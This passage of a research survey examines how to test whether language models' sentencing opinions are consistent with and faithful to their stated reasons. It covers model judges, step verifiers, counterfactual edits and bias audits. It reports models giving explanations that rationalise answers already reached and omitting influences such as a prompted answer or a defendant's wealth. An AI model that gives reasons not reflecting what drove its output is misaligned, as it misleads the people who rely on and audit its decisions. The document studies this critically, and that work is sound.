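Kang and colleagues trained their models to write in four fixed steps, so a judge that looked for those steps would have favoured JPO's output for its format. To avoid this, they had a language model rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 and left the template out of its instructions. This makes the comparison with other models fairer, but the rating still combines several qualities. If an answer has accurate facts and the right articles but a sentence that doesn't fit, one judge could give it a 4 and another a 2, depending on how much weight each gives to the last step. Kang and colleagues describe these ratings as supporting evidence that can't replace an external audit.

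The question used to train MSR², which looks up local guidelines, is much more precise. The judge rates a list of sentencing factors from 1 to 10 on how well the case facts support them. It deducts three to five points if the facts contradict a key factor, and one to three if the factors contradict each other. But the judge never sees the sentence, so its rating can't measure whether the sentence fits the factors.

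### How closely model judges agree with lawyers

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* tested this rating on 200 cases. Three legal experts and three models each rated the same lists of factors. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Raters | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-32B with the experts | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the experts | 0.431 |
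| GPT-4o with the experts | 0.318 |

Qwen3-32B, which also provided the training reward, came fairly close to agreeing with the experts as much as they agreed with one another. GPT-4o did much worse, possibly because it had seen fewer Chinese legal texts in training. So a result for one model judge doesn't carry over to another, even with the same prompt. Some of the disagreement between the models and the experts may come from their instructions, because the experts' guidelines told them to mark down lists that left out important factors, while the models' prompt has no explicit penalty for omissions.

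The figures for the experts are also modest. Although the experts were trained in the law and answered a narrower question than whether a sentence follows from its reasons, they often ranked the lists differently.

In the LEGIT study, two groups of Korean lawyers agreed much more closely. Their scores for answers to 44 problems had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for reliable ratings is about 0.67. Alpha between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. All of these figures are probably higher because half of the LEGIT score depends on the final order, which is easy to mark. The lawyers agreed with each other less on the labels for individual issues, with a macro F1 of 71 percent. Macro F1 was 62 percent between the lawyers and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 56 percent between the lawyers and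 GPT-4.1.

Most of the models' errors were giving credit for issues that the lawyers considered missing or wrongly decided, often because the models mistook one legal concept for a similar one. In sentencing, a model judge with this weakness might treat a confession after arrest as a voluntary surrender, and so accept a below-minimum sentence that the stated reasons don't allow. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and agreed less with the lawyers, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer judge. Model judges can also be too strict, as the false alarms on AR-BENCH showed.

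The same models also gave each answer a single rating from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment available to them. Most pairs of models agreed more closely on the separate small questions than on the single rating, though a few did not. Agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was 0.82 with the separate questions and 0.26 with the single rating. This is a good reason to divide a question about consistency into parts, provided that one part is about the connection between the reasons and the sentence.

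### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

A model can also check each step of the reasoning as another model writes it. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this on Hong Kong court cases. Their system, *LegalReasoner*, is different from LegalChainReasoner. If the verifier scores a step below 0.5, the system identifies the type of error and tries to correct it before continuing.

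The training label for each reasoning step is the lowest of three scores. Correctness measures whether the step agrees with the facts and follows legal logic. Progressiveness measures whether it moves the reasoning towards a judgment. Potential measures how often a model reaches the court's real decision when it completes the reasoning several times from that step. A step with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.33 therefore gets 0.33 and counts as an error.

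Taking the lowest score instead of a sum prevents a good result on one measure from making up for a bad result on another. But the potential score makes the verifier's ratings depend on the court's decision. Suppose an opinion wrongly finds that a robber was an accomplice and then reasons that the sentence must be lighter. The second step follows from the first, but it could get a low score because it leads away from the court's sentence. The verifier learns to predict whether reasoning is heading towards the court's result, which depends only partly on logic.

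On 160 steps that people had labelled, the verifier was right 85.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 83.5 percent, a difference of three or four steps. The steps came from the dataset's training portion, so the verifier may have been trained on some of them. If its errors were independent, the verifier would judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only about 46 percent of the time.

The checks still seem to improve outcomes. With verification and correction, LegalReasoner's accuracy rose from 74.49 to 80.27 percent on the Hong Kong cases and from 71.00 to 76.95 percent on a set of Chinese criminal cases.

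One of its eight error types, "sentencing bias", covers penalties that depart from the usual standards without justification. To correct it, the system retrieves similar cases and sentencing guidelines and reconsiders the aggravating and mitigating factors. Without this correction, the system's accuracy in predicting whether the court supported or rejected a claim fell by 1.19 points on the Chinese cases. Shi, Zhu and colleagues don't report how far the prison terms were from the court's, or whether they fitted the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the correction made sentences more consistent.

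### A rating question that hides the sentence

None of these protocols asks a rater to work out which terms the reasons support before seeing the actual term. The question below does, but it is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

The rater receives only the model's opinion and the date and province of the crime, not the real court's sentence or the prosecution's recommendation. The researcher removes every mention of the prison term from the opinion but keeps phrases such as "a substantial reduction is appropriate", because they are part of the reasoning.

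1. Assume that everything the opinion states about the crime and the defendant is true. Which offence and level of seriousness does it describe, and what is the statutory range?
2. List the factors that the opinion accepts. Does each call for a heavier or a lighter sentence, and does any of them permit or require a sentence below the minimum?
3. What are the shortest and longest terms, in months, that these reasons would support? If the opinion leaves either end open, what information is missing?

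The rater submits these answers and can't change them afterwards. Only then does the researcher reveal the term and ask the last question.

4. The opinion imposes 115 months. Is this inside the range you gave? If not, which of the stated reasons does it conflict with?

Suppose the opinion describes the petrol-station robbery as ordinary robbery and cites the weapons and the admission of guilt. Three lawyers might answer as follows.

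| Rater | Range given | 115 months | 64 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | 38 to 60 | 55 months too long | 4 months too long |
| Lawyer 2 | 36 to 66 | 49 months too long | Inside |
| Lawyer 3 | 40 to 72 | 43 months too long | Inside |

All three raters reject 115 months, which would pass a check against the statutory range of 36 to 120 months. They disagree about 64 months, and their answers to the second and third questions should show why. Lawyer 1 may have given the weapons less weight or overlooked them.

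Researchers would need to report the width of the ranges along with the results. A lawyer who always answered "36 to 120 months" would never reject a lawful sentence for ordinary robbery, while one who gave a two-month range would reject nearly all of them.

The same questions would work for a model judge, as long as the term doesn't appear anywhere in its input until it has given a range. To test whether hiding the term matters, researchers could show it to a second group of lawyers from the start. If the second group's upper limits were closer to 115 months than the first group's, seeing the term would have influenced how they read the reasons.

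## Changing the facts or the reasons to see whether the sentence moves

A lawyer who works out a sentencing range before seeing the model's sentence can establish that the sentence fits the stated reasons, but not that those reasons helped produce it. To test that, researchers have to change something, run the model again and see whether the sentence changes as it should under the law. This counterfactual test shows different things depending on whether they change the facts of the case, the reasons in the opinion, or a detail that should make no difference.

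### Reasons that fit but do nothing

A language model writes an opinion a word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece can depend on everything before it. When the model reaches the prison term, its input contains both the case facts and the reasons it has written. The term may depend on those reasons or only on the facts, and the opinion can read the same either way.

The reasons may depend on the sentence, as they do by design in JUSTICE, which predicts the term first. A model that writes its reasons first could also fit them to a particular term if the facts already point it to that term.

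*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of faithful reasoning that are easily confused here. Under the weaker one, reasoning is faithful if the written step and the answer both match the correct solution. Under the stronger one, researchers replace the step with one that doesn't follow from the question, and the answer has to follow from the replacement. In the petrol-station case, the stronger test would combine the facts of one robbery with the reasons for another.

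| Case facts | Stated reasons | Term if it depends only on the reasons | Term if it depends only on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | Knives | About 42 months | About 42 months |
| Knives | Firearms | At least 120 months | About 42 months |
| Firearms | Knives | About 42 months | At least 120 months |
| Firearms | Firearms | At least 120 months | At least 120 months |

In an ordinary opinion the facts and the reasons agree, so we can only tell which of them the prison term depends on by looking at the rows where they don't match.

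### What each change can show

Suppose researchers change the knives to firearms in the case facts and let the model write a new opinion. If the term rises to 120 months or more, the model responded to a fact that the law treats as decisive. This doesn't show whether the written reasons affected the term, because the new facts could have changed it directly. If the new opinion mentions firearms but still imposes 42 months, it is also inconsistent, and a range check would catch it.

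Researchers can test whether the stated reasons affect the sentence by changing a stated factor while leaving the facts alone. They might stop the opinion just before the sentence, delete the admission of guilt from the reasons, and let the model continue. If the sentence stays the same, the admission may have played no part. But the model may instead have found the admission in the case facts, or another stated factor may have been enough to justify the same sentence.

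A legally irrelevant detail, such as the defendant's religion, should not change the prison term. If the term changes while the stated reasons stay the same, something not stated in the opinion influenced it. If the term doesn't change, other irrelevant details could still affect it.

All of these tests need a baseline, because a model can give 42 months on one run and 46 on the next with nothing changed. Researchers can run each version many times and compare the averages.

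### Editing one decisive fact

To test their JPO models, Kang and colleagues had legal collaborators edit one fact in each of 500 test cases in a way that should change the outcome, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. Kang and colleagues then counted the cases in which the cited article, the charge or the sentence moved in the legally correct direction. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 43 percent of cases before training, 61 percent after supervised training and 83 percent after JPO.

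A case counted if any one of the three outputs changed, so the test doesn't isolate the sentence. For the kinds of edits described, though, most of the changes were probably in the sentence. Article 234 covers both minor and serious intentional injury, and Article 266 covers every level of fraud. Changing a minor injury to a serious one should therefore leave the article number and the charge the same.

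The test also seems to have measured only the direction of the change. In the drainage-pipe case, the model imposed 10 months for a minor injury. For a serious injury, the range would usually have been 36 to 120 months. A rise from 10 to 13 months goes in the expected direction but leaves the sentence far below that range. A stricter test would require the new sentence to fall within the implied range for the edited case.

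Clean edits are hard to make. *PROSE* (2026), which studies models' tendency to convict, gives detailed instructions for turning a guilty defendant into an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence. The edit must keep the same people, places and events, and replace any sentence that contradicts the new fact. For repeated conduct, it must cover every act that could establish the charge on its own. In a sentencing test, turning a robbery with firearms into an ordinary one would likewise require removing the guns from both petrol stations.

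A model that ignored its own reasoning and predicted the sentence directly from the facts could also score 83 percent, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they take the rise to that score as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The figures do show that JPO made the model respond better to decisive facts, which is valuable in itself. In 85 of the 500 cases, though, none of the outputs moved as expected.

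### Explanations written backwards from the answer

Kang and colleagues ran a related experiment on the explanations used in JPO's supervised stage. In early trials, the larger model that wrote these explanations tended to start from the court's judgment and argue backwards, so the researchers told it to reason from the facts to the articles, the charge and then the sentence. To measure the effect, they trained another version on answer-first explanations, with everything else unchanged.

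| Explanations used in training | Sentence score, supervised | Sentence score, JPO | Moved as expected, JPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.404 | 0.522 | 60% |
| Facts first | 0.422 | 0.551 | 83% |

The two JPO models are almost equally accurate, with scores equivalent to errors of about 22 and 20 percent, but one responded to the edited facts far less often. Comparing only their accuracy would have missed this, the main difference between them. The answer-first model did no better on the edited cases than the supervised model trained on facts-first explanations, which scored 61 percent.

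The instructions control the order of the explanation, but the larger model was given the court's judgment in both versions, so the facts-first explanations may not record genuine reasoning. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be rationalisations. To remove this problem, the researchers would have to withhold the judgment from the larger model. They could then keep only the explanations that reached the court's result.

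### Editing the reasons themselves

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose a test of whether a stated reason matters. If we can replace the reason with its opposite and still get the same answer, the reason is irrelevant to that answer. No one seems to have published such an experiment on the reasons in a criminal sentencing opinion. The closest experiments use legal questions with only a few possible answers.

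One of them swaps the legal authority. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models whether a state had violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about a different article while keeping the facts of the case the same. For example, a prison that reads a detainee's medical letters may violate Article 8, on private life, but probably not Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Swapping the article changed the verdict in 31 to 59 percent of cases across six open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Rewording the question without changing the article changed it in 14 to 23 percent of cases across the five models tested this way.

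These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because the right verdict can be the same for both articles. In a test on confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues avoided this problem by picking out the 12 of 30 cases in which the right answers differed, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict every time. The models did so in six to eight of the 12. They had usually named the clause they were asked about, which suggests that naming a provision is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. But some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes, and the swap changes the question as well as the authority.

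In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest alone. At most 22 percent of answers changed. This may be reasonable, because the surrounding text often shows what the precedent decided. Deleting "Article 67" from a sentencing opinion could have just as little effect if the opinion still described the defendant's surrender.

A more direct method changes the reasoning while the model is writing it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each question. They placed this argument at the start of another model's reasoning and let that model continue. They counted the model as faithful if its reasoning or answer changed and both the original and new outputs were coherent, meaning that they explained any change of position.

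Twelve open-weight models met this standard in 50 percent of cases overall and in 70 percent of the legal ones, which were multiple-choice questions. On the legal questions, rates ranged from 40 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 91 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In most failures, the model responded incoherently to the inserted argument, for example by accepting it and then giving its original answer without explanation. A sentencing opinion has the same fault if it argues for leniency and then imposes a sentence near the maximum.

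The formula counts a model as unfaithful if it correctly points out the flaw in the inserted argument and keeps its original position throughout, because nothing has changed. The same could happen in sentencing if researchers inserted a finding of voluntary surrender that the facts contradict. A model should arguably reject that finding, so a test that rewards following it would favour models that don't check findings against the facts.

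Han and colleagues also compared two small models at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training reduced faithfulness from 60 to 46 percent in one model and from 61 to 51 percent in the other. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and format. JPO's rewards are different, and its models became more responsive to edited facts, but Kang and colleagues' test can't rule out that the models also came to depend less on their written reasons.

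### Does written reasoning matter when there is no single right answer?

Choosing a prison term is less like arithmetic than like soft reasoning problems, such as analytical and commonsense questions. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied these problems in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They found that models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning relied heavily on their own reasoning text, while ordinary chat models and models trained directly to reason often wrote text that justified an answer already reached. JPO's supervised stage also trains a small model on a larger one's explanations, so its models may rely on their reasoning text too, but this has not been tested.

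Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that written reasoning can influence an answer without faithfully reflecting how the model reached it. For example, a sentencing model could arrive at 48 months from the facts, write down a base sentence of 60 months and a reduction of 20 percent because they give 48, and then calculate the final term from those numbers. Editing the numbers would change the sentence, even though they were a rationalisation of a term the model had already reached.

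Getting the same sentence with and without reasons doesn't show that the reasons were an afterthought. A model that gives 42 months both times may already have strongly favoured that sentence. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers mostly stayed the same on questions where the model already strongly favoured one answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where its preference was weak.

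Even when the answer changes, the edit may have disrupted the model without the content of the edited step mattering. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that the usual method, editing the text, overstates how much answers depend on that text. It instead uses artificial problems where the answer that should follow from an altered step is known. It alters the model's internal processing of the step and requires the answer to change to that exact value.

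Sentencing researchers could adopt the requirement of an exact target even if they only edit text. In the invented example below, a model's opinion on ordinary robbery sets a base sentence and a percentage reduction for a confession. The researchers cut the opinion off before it states the term, make one edit without changing the case facts, and let the model continue.

| Edit | Base sentence | Reduction | Term that follows |
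|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 20% | 48 months |
| Different wording, same content | 60 months | 20% | 48 months |
| Smaller reduction | 60 months | 10% | 54 months |
| Lower base sentence | 50 months | 20% | 40 months |

A model that outputs 54 and 40 months is using the stated numbers, and one that stays at 48 is not. A model that moves to 51 after every edit, including the change of wording, is probably just unstable. These edits also avoid contradicting the facts, because the law leaves the base sentence and the size of the reduction partly to the court.

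An edit may make the original term less likely without changing what the model outputs. *LIFT* (2025) measures this with

effect of a step = ln *p*(answer | original reasoning) − ln *p*(answer | edited reasoning).

If the probability of 48 months falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the effect is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, even though 48 months may still be the most likely term. The formula measures only how much less likely the original term became, not whether the probability shifted towards 54 months or towards 20, so researchers would also need to report the probabilities of the expected terms.

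Tests that edit a model's reasoning mostly require open-weight models. Han and colleagues found that companies often prevent users from changing a commercial model's reasoning, and that a model tends to treat reasoning pasted into the conversation as a message from the user. A buyer of a commercial sentencing tool would therefore need the developer's help to run these tests properly.

### Changing details the law ignores

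An irrelevant detail can influence the sentence through any of these routes. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,100 Chinese judgments, varying 65 attributes one at a time to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. Some attributes described the defendant or victim, such as sex, religion, wealth and household registration. Others described the judge, the lawyers or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each attribute, they left out crimes for which the law makes it relevant, such as bribery when they varied the defendant's occupation.

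The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most are small. They include Gemini Flash 1.5, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3, all now superseded. In the main analysis of 15 of them, changing an attribute altered the output in over 15 percent of judgments on average (about 18 percent elsewhere in the text). Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models can give different answers to identical prompts.

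A regression separates a steady influence from random changes. For each attribute, Hu and colleagues estimated

ln(sentence + 1) = constant + α × attribute + case effect + error.

The case effect accounts for everything that stays the same between versions of one case, so α measures how the attribute shifts the sentence. If α were 0.05 for defendants without savings, a sentence of 42 months would become about 44. Random changes in both directions would largely cancel out.

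With 96 comparisons for each model and a significance threshold of 0.1, we would expect about ten to look significant by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many significant results as they found. This probability was low for 14 of the 15 models. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true, since "female" and "non-binary" are both compared with the same "male" versions. But that seems unlikely to explain a pattern found in nearly every model.

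The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten of the 13 models compared on it, while the victim's age had a significant effect in only one. The level of the court was among the most influential attributes. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences. That association exists in past judgments, but it doesn't justify a longer sentence when the facts are the same.

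More accurate models tended to show more bias, probably because they had learned the patterns in real sentences more closely. But none was very accurate. Their sentences differed from the court's by about 65 months on average, so a much better model may not have the same biases.

The experiment shows what influences the sentence, but not whether the sentence matches the stated reasons, because the prompt told the models to answer without explanation. If researchers repeated it and asked for full opinions, a difference between a rich and a poor defendant could take two forms. The reasons might be identical while the sentences differ, at 42 and 45 months. Or the opinion on the poor defendant might also describe the remorse as less sincere, so that the bias enters through the reasons. Each opinion could still be consistent with its sentence, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason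 to suspect bias.

Experiments outside law suggest that models often leave such influences out of their explanations. Barez and colleagues describe tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. When the models used the suggestion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models are dated, but a model might similarly copy a prosecutor's recommended sentence and then explain the term entirely by the weapons and the admission of guilt.

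### Which phrases affect the charge

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) masked combinations of phrases rather than changing one detail at a time. Legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each case description, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For each one, the researchers recorded a score for how strongly the model favoured a particular judgment, such as a conviction for assault.

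From these scores they calculated the effect of phrases acting together. If *v* is the score, the joint effect of two phrases is, in simplified form,

joint effect = *v*(both) − *v*(only A) − *v*(only B) + *v*(neither).

Suppose the score is 0 with neither phrase, 1 with only "holding a knife", 2 with only "robbed" and 4 with both. The joint effect is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1, the amount the combination adds beyond the phrases' separate effects.

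Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe, bit him and slightly injured him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. For the judgment on Andy, "bit" is relevant and "with a shovel" is forbidden. SaulLM-7B, a legal model, correctly favoured assault, but only 41.5 percent of the total strength of its effects came from acceptable combinations. The forbidden phrase "with a shovel" raised the score by 0.93, about twice as much as "slightly injured".

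The audit covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using English and Chinese cases. Generally, more than half of the effects were unreliable by this standard. The standard is strict, though, because a combination that requires all its phrases to be present counts as entirely unreliable if even one of them is forbidden, whether the combination raises or lowers the score. For example, the forbidden word "death" made the model less likely to choose assault for Andy. That might reflect confusion about who killed Charlie, but the word could also be necessary to tell the two men's acts apart.

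In a robbery case, SaulLM's output changed from "robbery" to "not mentioned" when Chen and colleagues changed the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer. This is clearer evidence of a problem, because the victim's occupation has no bearing on whether the two men committed robbery. Most of the effects in this case were reliable, so even a fairly small unreliable influence can decide the result.

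The audit measures how phrases in the case description affect the judgment, but it doesn't examine prison terms or reasons that a model has written. Researchers could apply the same method to an opinion by masking the factors it states and measuring how the score for the original term changes. If masking the weapons and the admission had no effect but masking the defendant's occupation did, the stated reasons would be unfaithful.

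### The same question about human judges

Human judges' opinions can also leave out what influenced the sentence. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the federal judges were much more likely to affirm the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant, and none of them mentioned sympathy. Which judge decided the case explained part of the differences between the Beijing sentences that Wu Yuhao studied, and presumably no court gives that as a reason.

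Hu and colleagues report that the biases in the models they tested tend to match those that earlier research found in courts. Where the defendant's sex affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones. Hu and colleagues also cite a Chinese study in which defendants with rural household registration received heavier sentences than those with urban registration. That comparison is looser, because the experiment by Hu and colleagues varied whether the registration was local, not whether it was rural.

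Studies of past judgments can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment can. Rural and urban defendants may differ in ways the records don't show, such as their ability to compensate the victim, and some of those differences are lawful reasons for a different sentence. The war crimes experiment avoided this problem by varying the defendant in an otherwise similar case, but it covered a single appeal and didn't ask the judges to choose a prison term. A model is easier to test because researchers can run the same case hundreds of times and change only the registration.

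The human evidence also suggests why a model's reasons might be incomplete. If courts give poorer defendants longer sentences and never mention their poverty, a model trained on those judgments can learn to do both.
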